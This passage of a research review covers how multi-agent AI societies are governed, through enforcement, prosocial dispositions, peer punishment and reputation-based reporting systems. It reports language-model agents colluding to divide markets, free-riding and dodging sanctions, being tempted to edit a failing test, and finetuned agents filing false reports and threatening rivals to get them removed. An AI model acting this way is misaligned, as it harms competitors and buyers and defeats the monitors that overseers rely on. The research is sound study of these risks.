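| Lopsided overproduction | 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |

The collusion tier runs from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe collusion) and depends on two measures. *Concentration* is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one sells everything. *Specialisation* is the standard deviation of a firm's output across products, divided by its average output. Pierucci and colleagues compared both with their values in the competitive equilibrium, where firms already specialise a little because their costs differ. A run counted as severe if, for example, concentration was more than 80 per cent above that benchmark or specialisation was more than 150 per cent above it.

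The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three configurations both firms used the same model, and in the other three they used different models. Each of the six configurations had 15 runs under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition. Every firm was told to maximise long-run profit and could see up to 30 rounds of market history.

In the ungoverned condition, the prompt contained no rules about competition. In the second condition, it contained a fixed text that prohibited colluding, dividing markets and restricting output to raise prices. In the third condition, the governance graph was in force, and each round's prompt contained a notice with the firm's standing, any penalties and advice on how to recover.

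| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean concentration above benchmark | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Mean specialisation above benchmark (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

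The written prohibition made little difference on average, and its effect varied between models. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. Pierucci and colleagues treated each configuration as one observation and obtained a p-value of 0.031, the lowest their test can give with six observations.

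Over the 90 enforced runs, the controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. Firms earned 30 credits and spent 24 of them. Only nine runs had no enforcement action. In the rest, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. The published rules therefore seem to have deterred few firms from the start, and most of the improvement probably came after the controller began to act.

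### How often a fine must follow

The deterrence condition shows how reliable such a system must be. Suppose dividing the market raises a firm's profit from 1,300 to 1,600 per round, a gain of 300. A fine of 35 per cent of the 1,600 is 560. Market division therefore no longer raises the firm's expected profit if the probability of a fine is at least 300 ÷ 560, or about 0.54.

| Fine | Amount | Smallest sufficient probability |
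|---|---|---|
| 35% of profit | 560 | 0.54 |
| 75% of profit | 1,200 | 0.25 |
| 100% of profit | 1,600 | 0.19 |

These probabilities apply to a firm that is already under warning. A firm in good standing can divide the market without penalty until it receives a warning, which itself carries no fine. A fine that continues for several rounds, however, costs more than the table assumes, so a lower probability would be enough. Pierucci and colleagues report how many fines the controller imposed but not how often market division led to one, so their published totals can't show whether the condition held.

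### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment's main weakness is that the collusion tier measures concentration and specialisation, which the Oracle also penalised. The notices also advised firms to "diversify across commodities". The experiment is therefore good evidence that firms spread their output more evenly under this system, but weaker evidence that buyers benefited.

When firms overproduce one good, the tier may not reflect what buyers pay. If each firm makes 80 units of its cheaper good and 5 of the other, the tier is 4, yet buyers pay 57.5, less than the 63.3 they would pay in the competitive equilibrium. The example is realistic, because firms in the experiment by Lin and colleagues often settled on splits of about 80 to 5. Pierucci and colleagues don't report prices or consumer welfare. Profits fell by 16 per cent under enforcement, but fines account for some of that fall.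 Prices, total output and profits before fines would show whether buyers gained, and the researchers could calculate all three from the quantities they stored.

It is also unclear whether the fines or the notices changed the firms' behaviour. Both the prohibition and the notices appeared in every prompt, but the prohibition never changed, while the notices reported each firm's standing and included instructions on what to do next. One notice in round 25 warned a firm that it was losing 100 per cent of its profits, although the latest penalty listed in the notice was from round 11. The notes to sellers in Yang and colleagues' marketplace showed that text can be an important part of a sanction.

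Two more conditions would separate the effects of the notices from those of the fines. Firms would receive notices without paying fines in one condition, and pay fines that they see only as lower profits in the other. A third condition could test whether clear advice is enough by including the advice to diversify in the written prohibition.

The comparison also favoured enforcement because the researchers chose the enforcement settings through several rounds of pilot tests, but they report no similar search for the best wording of the prohibition. The prohibition named market division but set no limit on specialisation, and it also included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit. A more concrete rule might have worked better, since most of the purchasing assistants that Okamoto and colleagues tested obeyed one without the threat of a penalty. A fair test would give both approaches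 the same number of pilot runs and include a prohibition with a numerical limit.

Finally, a market with two firms is unusually simple. If one firm gives up a product, only the other can take it over, so the monitor can easily tell who benefits. Suspension is also an odd remedy, because it leaves the other firm with a monopoly. Runs with three or more firms would show whether the monitor can still identify those responsible and whether suspension does less damage to competition.

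Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that their market omits contracts, private information, richer strategies and firms that enter or leave. They also warn that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds, and propose tests with more firms, more models and open communication. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues more broadly that incentives erode as participants adapt, so institutions have to update their rules or stop working. A manifest can make each update visible as a new version, but someone still has to decide who may approve it.

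### The case for relying on enforcement

In a companion paper, Pierucci and colleagues argue that safety in agent societies should not depend on what agents want. They point out that agents may pursue unintended goals or collude, and that a capable model may also ignore instructions that get in its way. A sanction can still work in all these cases if the agent responds to gains and losses.

They also argue that a governance graph is easier to verify than the agents themselves. To rule out harmful interactions between 100 agents, an auditor would have to examine 4,950 pairs. The graph would need checking only once, and the controller would then track 100 standings. However, the check includes whether each sanction exceeds the gain from a violation, and that gain can depend on which agents are in the market. New agents may find more profitable violations or collude in larger groups, so the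 check needs repeating as the population changes.

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested which properties of a system survive when its agents change. In a simulated settlement, inhabitants had duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. A ledger compared every attempted action with the actual state of the simulated world and rejected invalid ones. The researchers disabled parts of the inhabitants' decision-making, erased their memories during tasks, fed them false testimony and replaced them with a language model. The ledger never accepted a false claim that a duty was complete or accepted the same work twice.

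The inhabitants' productivity did depend on how they made decisions. Those that trusted the false testimony wasted about 900 actions per run, although the ledger refused all 5,455 of the resulting attempts. External rules can therefore guarantee which actions take effect without guaranteeing that agents do useful work. The ledger could check every claim against a complete record, but a monitor looking for collusion has no such record. Marsden and colleagues did not test a capable agent that was trying to get around the rules.

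Enforcement could also shape the agents' dispositions. Pierucci and colleagues propose *reinforcement learning through institutional feedback*, in which developers would let agents interact under a governance graph, collect examples of compliant behaviour and train a new model to imitate them. Another version would reward a model for its profit minus any penalties. People would not have to rate each action, but the model would also learn from the monitor's mistakes. In the Cournot market, for example, it could learn to diversify its output whether or not this helped buyers. A model might also learn to comply only when a notice is present.

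### The case for well-disposed agents

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that enforcement cannot replace agents that care about each other's welfare. Suppose two firms' agents build software together. A contract can require both to deliver code, but nobody can verify how carefully they worked. Each agent's payoff might be:

| | Other agent works carefully | Other agent does the minimum |
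|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | 6 | 3 |
| Does the minimum | 7 | 4 |

A self-interested agent always gains 1 by doing the minimum, so both end up with 4 instead of 6. A fine for failing to deliver changes nothing, because both deliver. Now suppose each agent values its own payoff plus λ times the total for both. If the other agent works carefully, doing the same is at least as good when

6 + 12λ ≥ 7 + 10λ

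which means that λ must be at least 0.5. The same value is enough if the other agent does the minimum. Agents that put this much weight on the total can therefore both work carefully without any change to the contract.

Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A contract has to treat situations alike if it cannot distinguish them, even if the best action differs between them. Under certain conditions, every possible contract therefore leaves some welfare unrealised. The most important condition is that, under any contract, self-interested agents will sometimes have no equilibrium that produces the best outcome. The theorem assumes this, so how widely it applies depends on how often real settings meet the condition. They acknowledge that the condition fails if a contract can cover everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome.

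They also tested five language models in a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort. The agents could negotiate either an informal agreement or a contract that a program would enforce. The table gives the models' average efficiency, where 100 per cent means they always reached the best joint outcome.

| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
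| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

The top row agrees with the Cournot experiment, in which firms were also instructed to pursue their own profit. Enforcement helped such agents much more than written rules alone did. But a large gap remained, because the agents usually cooperated on the action the contract covered and then saved effort on those it could not cover. The middle row suggests that written rules can sometimes work without enforcement. Models that were not instructed to be selfish did about as well under an agreement that nobody enforced. They had negotiated and approved that agreement themselves, whereas the Cournot firms received a prohibition from outside.

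Enforcement can also lock in a bad rule. In a fishing game, Huang and colleagues let agents write catch limits that a program enforced. The agents often set the limits far below what the pond could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which the limit was clearly inefficient. When the fish stock grew at a known rate, the group gained less in total with enforced contracts than with no contract.

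The results in the bottom row are near-perfect because the prompt told the agents to maximise the group's payoff. This shows that the models can follow such an instruction, but an owner could remove it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* notes that prosocial prompts and training help only when model providers and users choose to adopt them. Huang and colleagues also concede that a single selfish agent can cause a group of prosocial ones to collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code before cooperating. But that inspection would be monitoring, and refusing to cooperate with agents that fail it would be a sanction, so prosocial agents would still need some external enforcement.

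### Structures that need less policing

A better structure can make a system less dependent on both sanctions and good intentions. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) compares two cities. One has no property rights or traffic laws, so police have to supervise every interaction. In the other, clear rights and conventions make cooperation easier than conflict, and police deal mainly with unusual cases and serious breaches. Chai applies the comparison to the components of a single AI system, aiming to make bad behaviour disadvantageous, detectable and correctable, and accepts that human oversight will remain necessary.

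The same reasoning applies to markets. In AMELI's auction, the winning buyer takes on a debt that someone may later have to enforce. If the auction held the buyer's money before accepting a bid, there would be no debt to enforce. Holding the money would not ensure that the goods were of the promised quality, so buyers might still need a way to complain.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight conditions, including a version of the governance graph, in a market of 18 language-model agents. Each agent produced one good and had to trade for two others, but either side of a trade could take the other's goods without delivering its own. As the runs went on, the researchers added up to 16 programs that disrupted trade.

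Mediation performed best. Agents voted on a design for a neutral mediator and could then delegate trades to it. If both sides delegated and the design called for a fair exchange, the mediator delivered both sets of goods, so neither agent could cheat on that trade. Ng and Shen then used language models to attack the mediated market and revised the attackers' instructions through six versions. The most effective version reduced honest agents' utility by 13.3 per cent, but the market did not collapse.

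## When agents punish each other

Agents can enforce norms by punishing each other directly, without a controller or other central body. But each agent that punishes has to use its own resources, and most of the benefit goes to others.

### Who pays for punishment

Suppose the four-player public goods game has a second stage in each round. After seeing what everyone contributed, a player can pay 1 token to take 3 tokens from another, and all four tokens leave the game. If three players give all 20 tokens and the fourth keeps everything, the givers have 24 tokens each and the keeper has 44, which is 12 more than the keeper would have had by giving. The others can cancel that gain by paying 4 tokens in total to take 12 from the keeper.

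A purely selfish giver never buys them in the last round, because it would end with 20 tokens instead of 24 and the keeper has no later round in which to behave better. A selfish keeper can work this out and ignore the threat. The threat fails in every earlier round too, by the same backward reasoning that rules out giving. As Fehr and Gächter note, if all players are selfish and know this about each other, adding a punishment stage should change nothing.

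Selfish punishment can pay if the target reacts to it. Suppose the keeper would give everything in the next round after losing 12 tokens, but would otherwise keep everything again. Over the two rounds, the three givers earn:

| | Giver that pays for the punishment | Each giver that does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| One giver punishes | 52 | 56 |
| Nobody punishes | – | 48 |

Each giver would rather punish the keeper than let it carry on, but would prefer that another giver do the punishing. An agent that benefits from the order sanctions create but leaves the sanctioning to others is *second-order free-riding*. If all three givers wait for someone else to act, the keeper goes unpunished.

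The four units of punishment also destroy 16 tokens in total, while the keeper's change of behaviour adds 12 tokens per round to the group's earnings. The group therefore has a net gain only if the keeper continues giving for at least two rounds.

### People punish anyway

Fehr and Gächter tested the selfish prediction on 112 students, who played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Their prices for punishment differed from those above. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for the round, and the cost to the punisher rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. Some players met a new group every round. Others stayed in the same group, but the screen listed its members in random order, so nobody could build a reputation.

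| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5 per cent of players gave everything in the final round. People paid to punish even when they had almost no chance of meeting the same group again. They mostly punished players who gave less than the others, and punished them harder the less they gave. In the fixed groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two thirds of their earnings for the round. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment was allowed, which suggests players expected it before they experienced it. Fehr and Gächter think anger makes the threat credible, because angry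 people punish even when it doesn't pay.

People will also move to a group that allows sanctions. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published an experiment in 2006 in which players chose between a group with rewards and punishments and a group with neither. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who later adapted the experiment for language models, people moved to the sanctioning group even when they had at first preferred the other. By the end, 92.9 per cent had joined it, and free-riding there had almost disappeared.

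Players sometimes punish those who contribute most, which Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues call antisocial punishment in *Justine Effect* (2014). Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in 2008 that it varied between societies. One motive is revenge by free-riders against the cooperators they think punished them. Where antisocial punishment is common, contributing no longer protects a player from being punished, and sanctions lose much of their effect.

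Peer punishment can also support a norm that helps nobody. Polycentric arrangements like Ostrom's commons rely on users to enforce rules that suit local conditions, but users can enforce unsuitable rules just as firmly. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* tested this with a game in which contributing was inefficient for the group, and found that punishment still helped enforce a norm of contributing.

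### Learning a norm from public sanctions

Reinforcement-learning researchers asked whether artificial agents could develop norms of their own through peer punishment. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, made every punishment visible to every agent but kept the agents' rewards and decision-making private. Each agent used the public record to train a classifier, a small network that predicted whether the group would punish what another agent had been doing. The agent then received an extra internal reward or penalty:

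- If it punished another agent and the classifier put the chance of group disapproval at 50 per cent or more, it earned a bonus.
- If it punished when the classifier put that chance below 50 per cent, it paid a penalty twice as large as the bonus.
- If it did not punish, it received neither.

In one of the two test games, agents could plant red, green or blue berries. Each colour grew faster the larger its share of the field, so the agents did best by agreeing on one. Half of them preferred to eat red berries and the other half green. Planting also took time away from eating, which tempted agents to leave the planting to others. Agents took on the colour of the last berry they had planted and could turn grey after eating, so the others could usually tell who was planting and which colour. They punished each other with a beam that froze the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards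 removed the target from the game for a while and deducted 10 points from its score.

With the classifier, agents usually made one colour dominant and earned more than ordinary learners did. They didn't punish less often in total, so the improvement came from whom they punished. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect. If agents acting nearly at random early on happen to punish green planters slightly more than red ones, the classifiers learn the pattern, agents earn bonuses for repeating it, and planting green reduces an agent's reward.

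The process can settle on a bad norm in the same way. In some runs the agents converged on blue berries, which none of them preferred, because early chance patterns had favoured blue. To change to red or green, many agents would have had to stop punishing the change at about the same time.

In the second game, about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from punishments they had observed themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with the full public record. The benefit also faded if the classifier never stopped learning. One possible reason is that once agents give up a forbidden act, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting that the group will punish it.

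This design assumes away much of the second-order problem, because the internal bonus rewards agents for punishing. A developer can build such a bonus into its own agents, but a market operator can't count on other companies to do so. The public record is easier to use in a market where agents have many owners. People also seem to learn from such examples. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* studied whether people learn how to respond to new violations by watching others punish different ones.

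### Practice with a pointless rule

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that a useless rule can make a useful one work better. Their agents gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted with a delay, so agents had trouble learning which berry had made them ill. When eating the poisonous berry was taboo, other agents immediately punished those that ate it, and this taught agents to avoid the berry sooner than the illness did.

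The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. This rule did direct harm, since agents punished each other for eating good food, yet the population's total returns went up. Köster and colleagues explain that enforcement is a skill agents must learn through practice. An agent has to recognise a violation, reach the offender and carry out the punishment. The pointless rule gave agents more occasions to practise, and they used the same skill to enforce the rule against poison.

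This benefit probably matters less for language-model agents, which can follow an instruction to fine another agent without thousands of practice attempts. They more often have trouble deciding whether to punish and whom.

### Language models that can choose their group

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models the same choice that Gürerk and colleagues had given people. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds, and each agent could change groups every round. Members of the sanctioning group could spend up to 20 tokens on sanctions, on top of the 20 they could contribute. Each token spent on sanctions either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. Agents couldn't talk to each other, and their names changed every round. The prompts didn't give them a goal.

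The researchers compared four ordinary language models with five versions of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
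| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

Each of the five reasoning versions contributed less than any of the four ordinary models. o1-mini's explanation for one choice was that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise the model's own payoff. Agents in groups where cooperation grew appealed to the common good far more often than agents in groups where it collapsed. But these stated reasons may not be what produced the models' choices.

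The table doesn't establish that reasoning causes free-riding, because the two sets of models also differ in many other ways. The only direct comparison is between the three reasoning settings of o3-mini. Average contributions rose with more reasoning, but free-riding was also most common at the highest setting. The researchers ran that setting and o1-preview only once each, and everything else five times.

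The agents most inclined to free-ride could avoid punishment by staying out of the sanctioning group. The model o1-mini did so in 72 per cent of its choices, whereas people moved into the group. Enforcement that agents can opt out of may therefore fail to reach those who most need deterring.

Punishment also reduced earnings. Without it, agents that contributed as much as Llama's would have averaged about 51.2 tokens per round, since each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's earnings and rewards only move tokens between agents. Llama's agents averaged 46.8. GPT-4o's agents contributed 5 tokens fewer but never punished anyone, and they averaged 48.1. Punishment can be worth this loss if cooperation would otherwise collapse, but the experiment can't show whether it was, because Llama's agents had the option to punish in every run.

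### When a punishment stage lowers contributions

The June 2026 study *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* compared the same models with and without a punishment stage. It used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion adjustable parameters, in the four-player game with ten rounds. With the punishment stage, an agent could anonymously assign up to 10 points to each of the others after each round of contributions. Each point cost the agent 1 token and took 3 from the target.

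In the study's human comparison data, punishment raised the average final-round contribution from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the Qwen agents, the average fell slightly with punishment at every size. The last column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means the agents punished generosity.

| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
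|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Revenge doesn't explain the punishment of high contributors. The amount of punishment an agent received in one round barely correlated with the amount it dealt out in the next. In the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, the bias against high contributors was already strong in round one, before any agent had been punished. The word "punishment" doesn't explain the lower contributions either, because calling the same sanction a deduction, a fee or points didn't consistently raise contributions.

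The study treats the targeting results as provisional because they changed direction between model sizes and shifted with the wording. Its software also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than the data show.

### Why the results differ from those for people

Part of the gap between people and the Qwen agents comes from how much each gave without punishment. People who couldn't punish had almost stopped contributing by the final round, so they had plenty of room to improve. The Qwen agents were still giving between 8 and 15.6 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model could have gained at most 4.4 tokens, so it couldn't have matched the human increase of 12. But this can't explain why the agents' contributions fell.

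Contributions could fall because agents punish those who contribute more. With a figure of 0.62 in the last column, an agent that contributes 10 more tokens receives about 6 more punishment points, which take away about 19 tokens. An agent that learned from this would contribute less. However, the 3 billion model had the largest drop without punishing high contributors more, and the 32 billion model mostly punished low contributors, as people do, but still gained nothing.

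The study ruled out the wording as the cause of the lower contributions and attributes them to the economic cost of the sanction, but it never varied that cost. It also found that these models seem to learn a way of playing this kind of game in training and stick to it across rounds, which may help explain why punishment didn't raise contributions. Human contributions without punishment fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' mostly stayed level or rose. Even when the prompt announced the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model almost always gave its usual amount. An agent that plays this way wouldn't respond much to a threat of punishment. But a completely fixed strategy can't explain why contributions were lower with punishment, because they wouldn't have changed at all.

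People may also get more information from a punishment than these agents did. *Punish and Voice* reports that punishment raises human cooperation when it comes with a message about the norm. The Qwen agents' neutral prompts never stated that anyone ought to contribute, and a loss of 3 tokens doesn't show an agent what it should have done. The notes to sellers in Yang and colleagues' marketplace also suggest that explanations matter, since they helped turn a loss into better behaviour.

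A simple experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could replace the agents' own punishments with a program that always punishes the lowest contributor, and tell half of the groups the reason for each punishment. If contributions rose even without the explanation, the problem was probably that agents had punished the wrong group members or that punishing was costly. If contributions rose only in the groups that received the explanation, the agents probably needed to know which norm they had broken. The experiment would also need to include newer models, since all the models in these two experiments date from 2024 or early 2025.

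### Learning that another agent was punished

Punishment can deter agents that only hear about it. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested this on three newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each agent had to fix a real bug in a piece of software, but one of the tests was wrong, so no correct fix could pass it. The rules prohibited editing the test. The agent then received a message saying that a peer, "Agent-22", had edited the test and reported the task as complete. The message had two versions, which differed in only one sentence. In one version, nobody had intervened or imposed a penalty, while in the other, someone had blocked and reversed the edit as a violation.

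| Across all three models and three set-ups | Peer went unpunished | Peer was punished |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 53 | 51 |
| Runs in which the agent edited the test | 0 | 0 |
| Runs in which the agent reported the problem to a human | 29 | 30 |

No agent broke the rule, even after reading that a peer had done so unpunished, so the result can't show whether punishing one agent deters others. It is still encouraging evidence that these models are willing to follow a clear rule. In two of the three set-ups, the instructions also told agents never to treat an unpunished precedent as permission. The third set-up left this out, and agents still made no edits in 16 runs with the unpunished peer and 14 with the punished one.

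The only hint of a difference came under the third set of instructions, where Fable reported the problem in 4 of 7 runs after reading about a punished peer and in 2 of 7 after reading about an unpunished one. With so few runs, this could easily be chance. Gemini often treated the story of the unpunished peer as a trap, so agents may discount such messages when they can't verify them. A better test would use a rule that agents break fairly often and a sanction record they can check.

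### Making punishment cheaper

If punishing costs less, fewer agents have a reason to leave it to others. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) simulates players on a grid who play in overlapping groups of five and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Some defect, some contribute without punishing, and some contribute and fine every defector a fixed amount. A fourth type doubles both the fine and what it spends on punishing, but only in groups where at least half the members contribute.

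Suppose the basic fine is 0.5 and imposing it costs 0.4. The effect of doubling depends heavily on who else is in the group:

| Group of five | Each defector's loss, basic → doubled | Each punisher's cost, basic → doubled |
|---|---|---|
| One defector, four punishers | 2.0 → 4.0 | 0.4 → 0.8 |
| Four defectors, one punisher | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.6 → 3.2 |

In the cooperative group, each punisher gives up 0.4 more and the defector loses another 2.0. In the hostile group, the lone punisher gives up 1.6 more, and each defector loses only another 0.5. Other players then see that punishers earn little and stop copying them. Doubling punishment in cooperative groups avoids that waste and puts the heaviest fines along the borders between cooperators and defectors, where defectors are most likely to switch.

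At a cost of 0.4 per fine, defectors stopped dominating the population once the basic fine reached about 0.46. Under the reverse rule, where punishers doubled their fines if fewer than half contributed, the threshold was about 0.54. The first threshold is 15 per cent lower, which shows that escalating among cooperators works with a smaller basic fine than escalating among defectors. The abstract presents this difference as an advantage over uniform punishment, but the comparison doesn't show how much either rule improves on a fixed fine.

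The simulation also makes second-order free-riding easier to overcome than it would be in practice. Once the defectors are gone, punishers have nobody left to fine, so their payoffs equal those of cooperators who never punish. In a real agent society, faults and new arrivals would keep producing violations, and false alarms would add more cases to punish. Punishing would therefore keep reducing punishers' payoffs, and agents that left the work to them would keep doing better than they did.

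## Reporting systems and false accusations

An agent has to use its own resources to punish another agent, but it can report one with almost no effort. It sends a message to the platform, which investigates and carries out any sanction. Platforms rely on these reports because closely checking every action of thousands of agents is expensive. Agents also see things that a central monitor may miss, such as a private message or a late delivery.

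An agent can also use a report to remove a competitor. Suppose 16 marketing agents share 64 customers equally, so each has 4. If reports lead to the removal of eight agents, the other eight have 8 customers each, whether or not the reports are true. The platform therefore has to evaluate the agent making a report as well as the agent being reported.

### Agents that accused their rivals

Ye and Steinhardt studied false reports in three simulated environments. Half the agents in each were good and half were bad, and each run lasted up to 15 rounds. Every agent's prompt listed the norms. Each round, an agent could report any number of others, giving a reason for each report. An agent that the system removed earned nothing for the rest of the run.

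| | Social media marketing | Chatbot competition | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a post promoting a product | Answer the same request as one opponent | Catch up to 100 fish per round |
| Reward | Votes from 64 simulated users | 1 for winning a vote of five simulated users | Number of fish caught |
| What an agent sees of others | The most popular posts | Its last opponent's answer | Everyone's last catch |
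| Source of the norms | Meta's advertising policies | OpenAI's usage policies and terms | A United Nations code on responsible fishing |

Ye and Steinhardt created some bad agents by finetuning (further training) a language model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. None of the examples concerned marketing, fishing or reporting. The matching good agents learned from good advice and secure code. Other bad agents were ordinary models given one of three prompts. The mildest told them to win at all costs, the next hinted at misusing the rules, and the most explicit told them to get rivals removed with false reports.

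The finetuned bad agents broke norms more often than the good ones, although their prompts included instructions to comply. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they also filed a much larger share of false reports. One explained its choice of target with "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few threatened competitors in private messages or asked other agents to report a third agent. When the system removed every reported agent, it removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones in these two environments.

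In the fishery, however, the finetuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by what each agent can gain. In marketing, removing any rival frees up votes, so an agent benefits as much from reporting an innocent rival as a guilty one. In the fishery, the agents that break the norms by overfishing also harm the others most. The stock grows by at most 225 fish per round, so eight agents could each take 28 fish per round indefinitely. One agent that takes 100 uses up 44 per cent of the growth, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting it.

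The fishing agents' accusations may also have been more accurate because the agents could see everyone's catches. The researchers' judge found violations by 55 per cent of fishing agents and 56 per cent of chatbots, so random accusations would have been about equally accurate in both groups. A higher rate of violations therefore can't explain the fishing agents' greater accuracy.

A platform can't count on selfish agents to report accurately, even when accurate reports would benefit them. When bad agents in the fishery were prompted to win at all costs, they filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds. In the other two environments, a finetuned version of GPT-OSS-120B, a model from a different developer, also filed mostly false reports, so the behavior wasn't specific to one model.

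### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. Each one after the first is meant to fix a weakness in an earlier one. *Naive* removes every agent that another agent reports, so an agent can remove a rival with a single false report.

*Checked* sends each report to a verifier, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The verifier scores the accused agent on the same scale as the researchers' judge, but it also reads the reporter's reason. The system removes the accused only for a score of 1, a clear violation. But every report requires a check, and a liar can keep making false reports without penalty. If the verifier wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of false accusations, independently each time, an innocent agent that a rival accused 14 times would have a 51 per cent chance of being removed.

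*Backfire* also removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. This makes lying dangerous, but it punishes honest mistakes in the same way. If the verifier rejects 5 per cent of an honest agent's reports, the agent has a 51 per cent chance of being removed by its fourteenth report, so it would do better to stay silent.

*RepVote* removes nobody for a false report. It gives each agent a reputation instead:

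reputation = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + f)

An agent's reputation depends on how many of its reports the verifier has confirmed and how many it has rejected. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, or about 0.67. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. The verifier checks the accused only when this score reaches 0.67. The system then updates the reputation of every agent that contributed and resets the score. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent with a poor record can do so only if others report the same agent.

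RepVote's weakness is that liars can protect their reputations by mixing in valid reports. An agent's reputation settles at 0.5 if half of its reports are false. If fewer than a third are false, it settles above 0.67, and the agent can keep triggering checks alone.

Making each false report count three times as much as a valid one helps, but an agent that lies half the time still settles at 0.25. *EscRepVote* therefore makes each false report count for more than the last. With a penalty factor of 3, the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9:

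reputation = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + 3 × f × (f + 1) ÷ 2)

For an agent with three valid and three false reports, the formulas give:

| | Calculation | Reputation | Such agents needed to trigger a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepVote | 5 ÷ 9 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Fixed weight of 3 | 5 ÷ 15 | 0.33 | 2 |
| EscRepVote | 5 ÷ 24 | 0.21 | 4 |

The difference grows with the number of reports. An agent that files 300 reports can keep its reputation at 0.67 or above with up to 100 false reports under RepVote, 42 with the fixed weight and 9 under EscRepVote.

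Because the suspicion score carries over between rounds, an agent with a reputation of 0.21 could still trigger a check by repeating its accusation for four rounds, unless the system counts each reporter only once. An owner could also escape a bad reputation by registering the agent again. An honest agent that has lost its reputation may struggle to recover it, because its record improves only when a check confirms one of its reports, and it can no longer trigger a check alone.

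### Which mechanism worked best

Ye and Steinhardt used 12 settings, combining three environments with four kinds of bad agent. In each setting, they tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that a mechanism had removed over the rounds. They combined these shares into a score, where 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random. The table summarises their results.

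| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings ranked first | Settings ranked first or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 | 3 |
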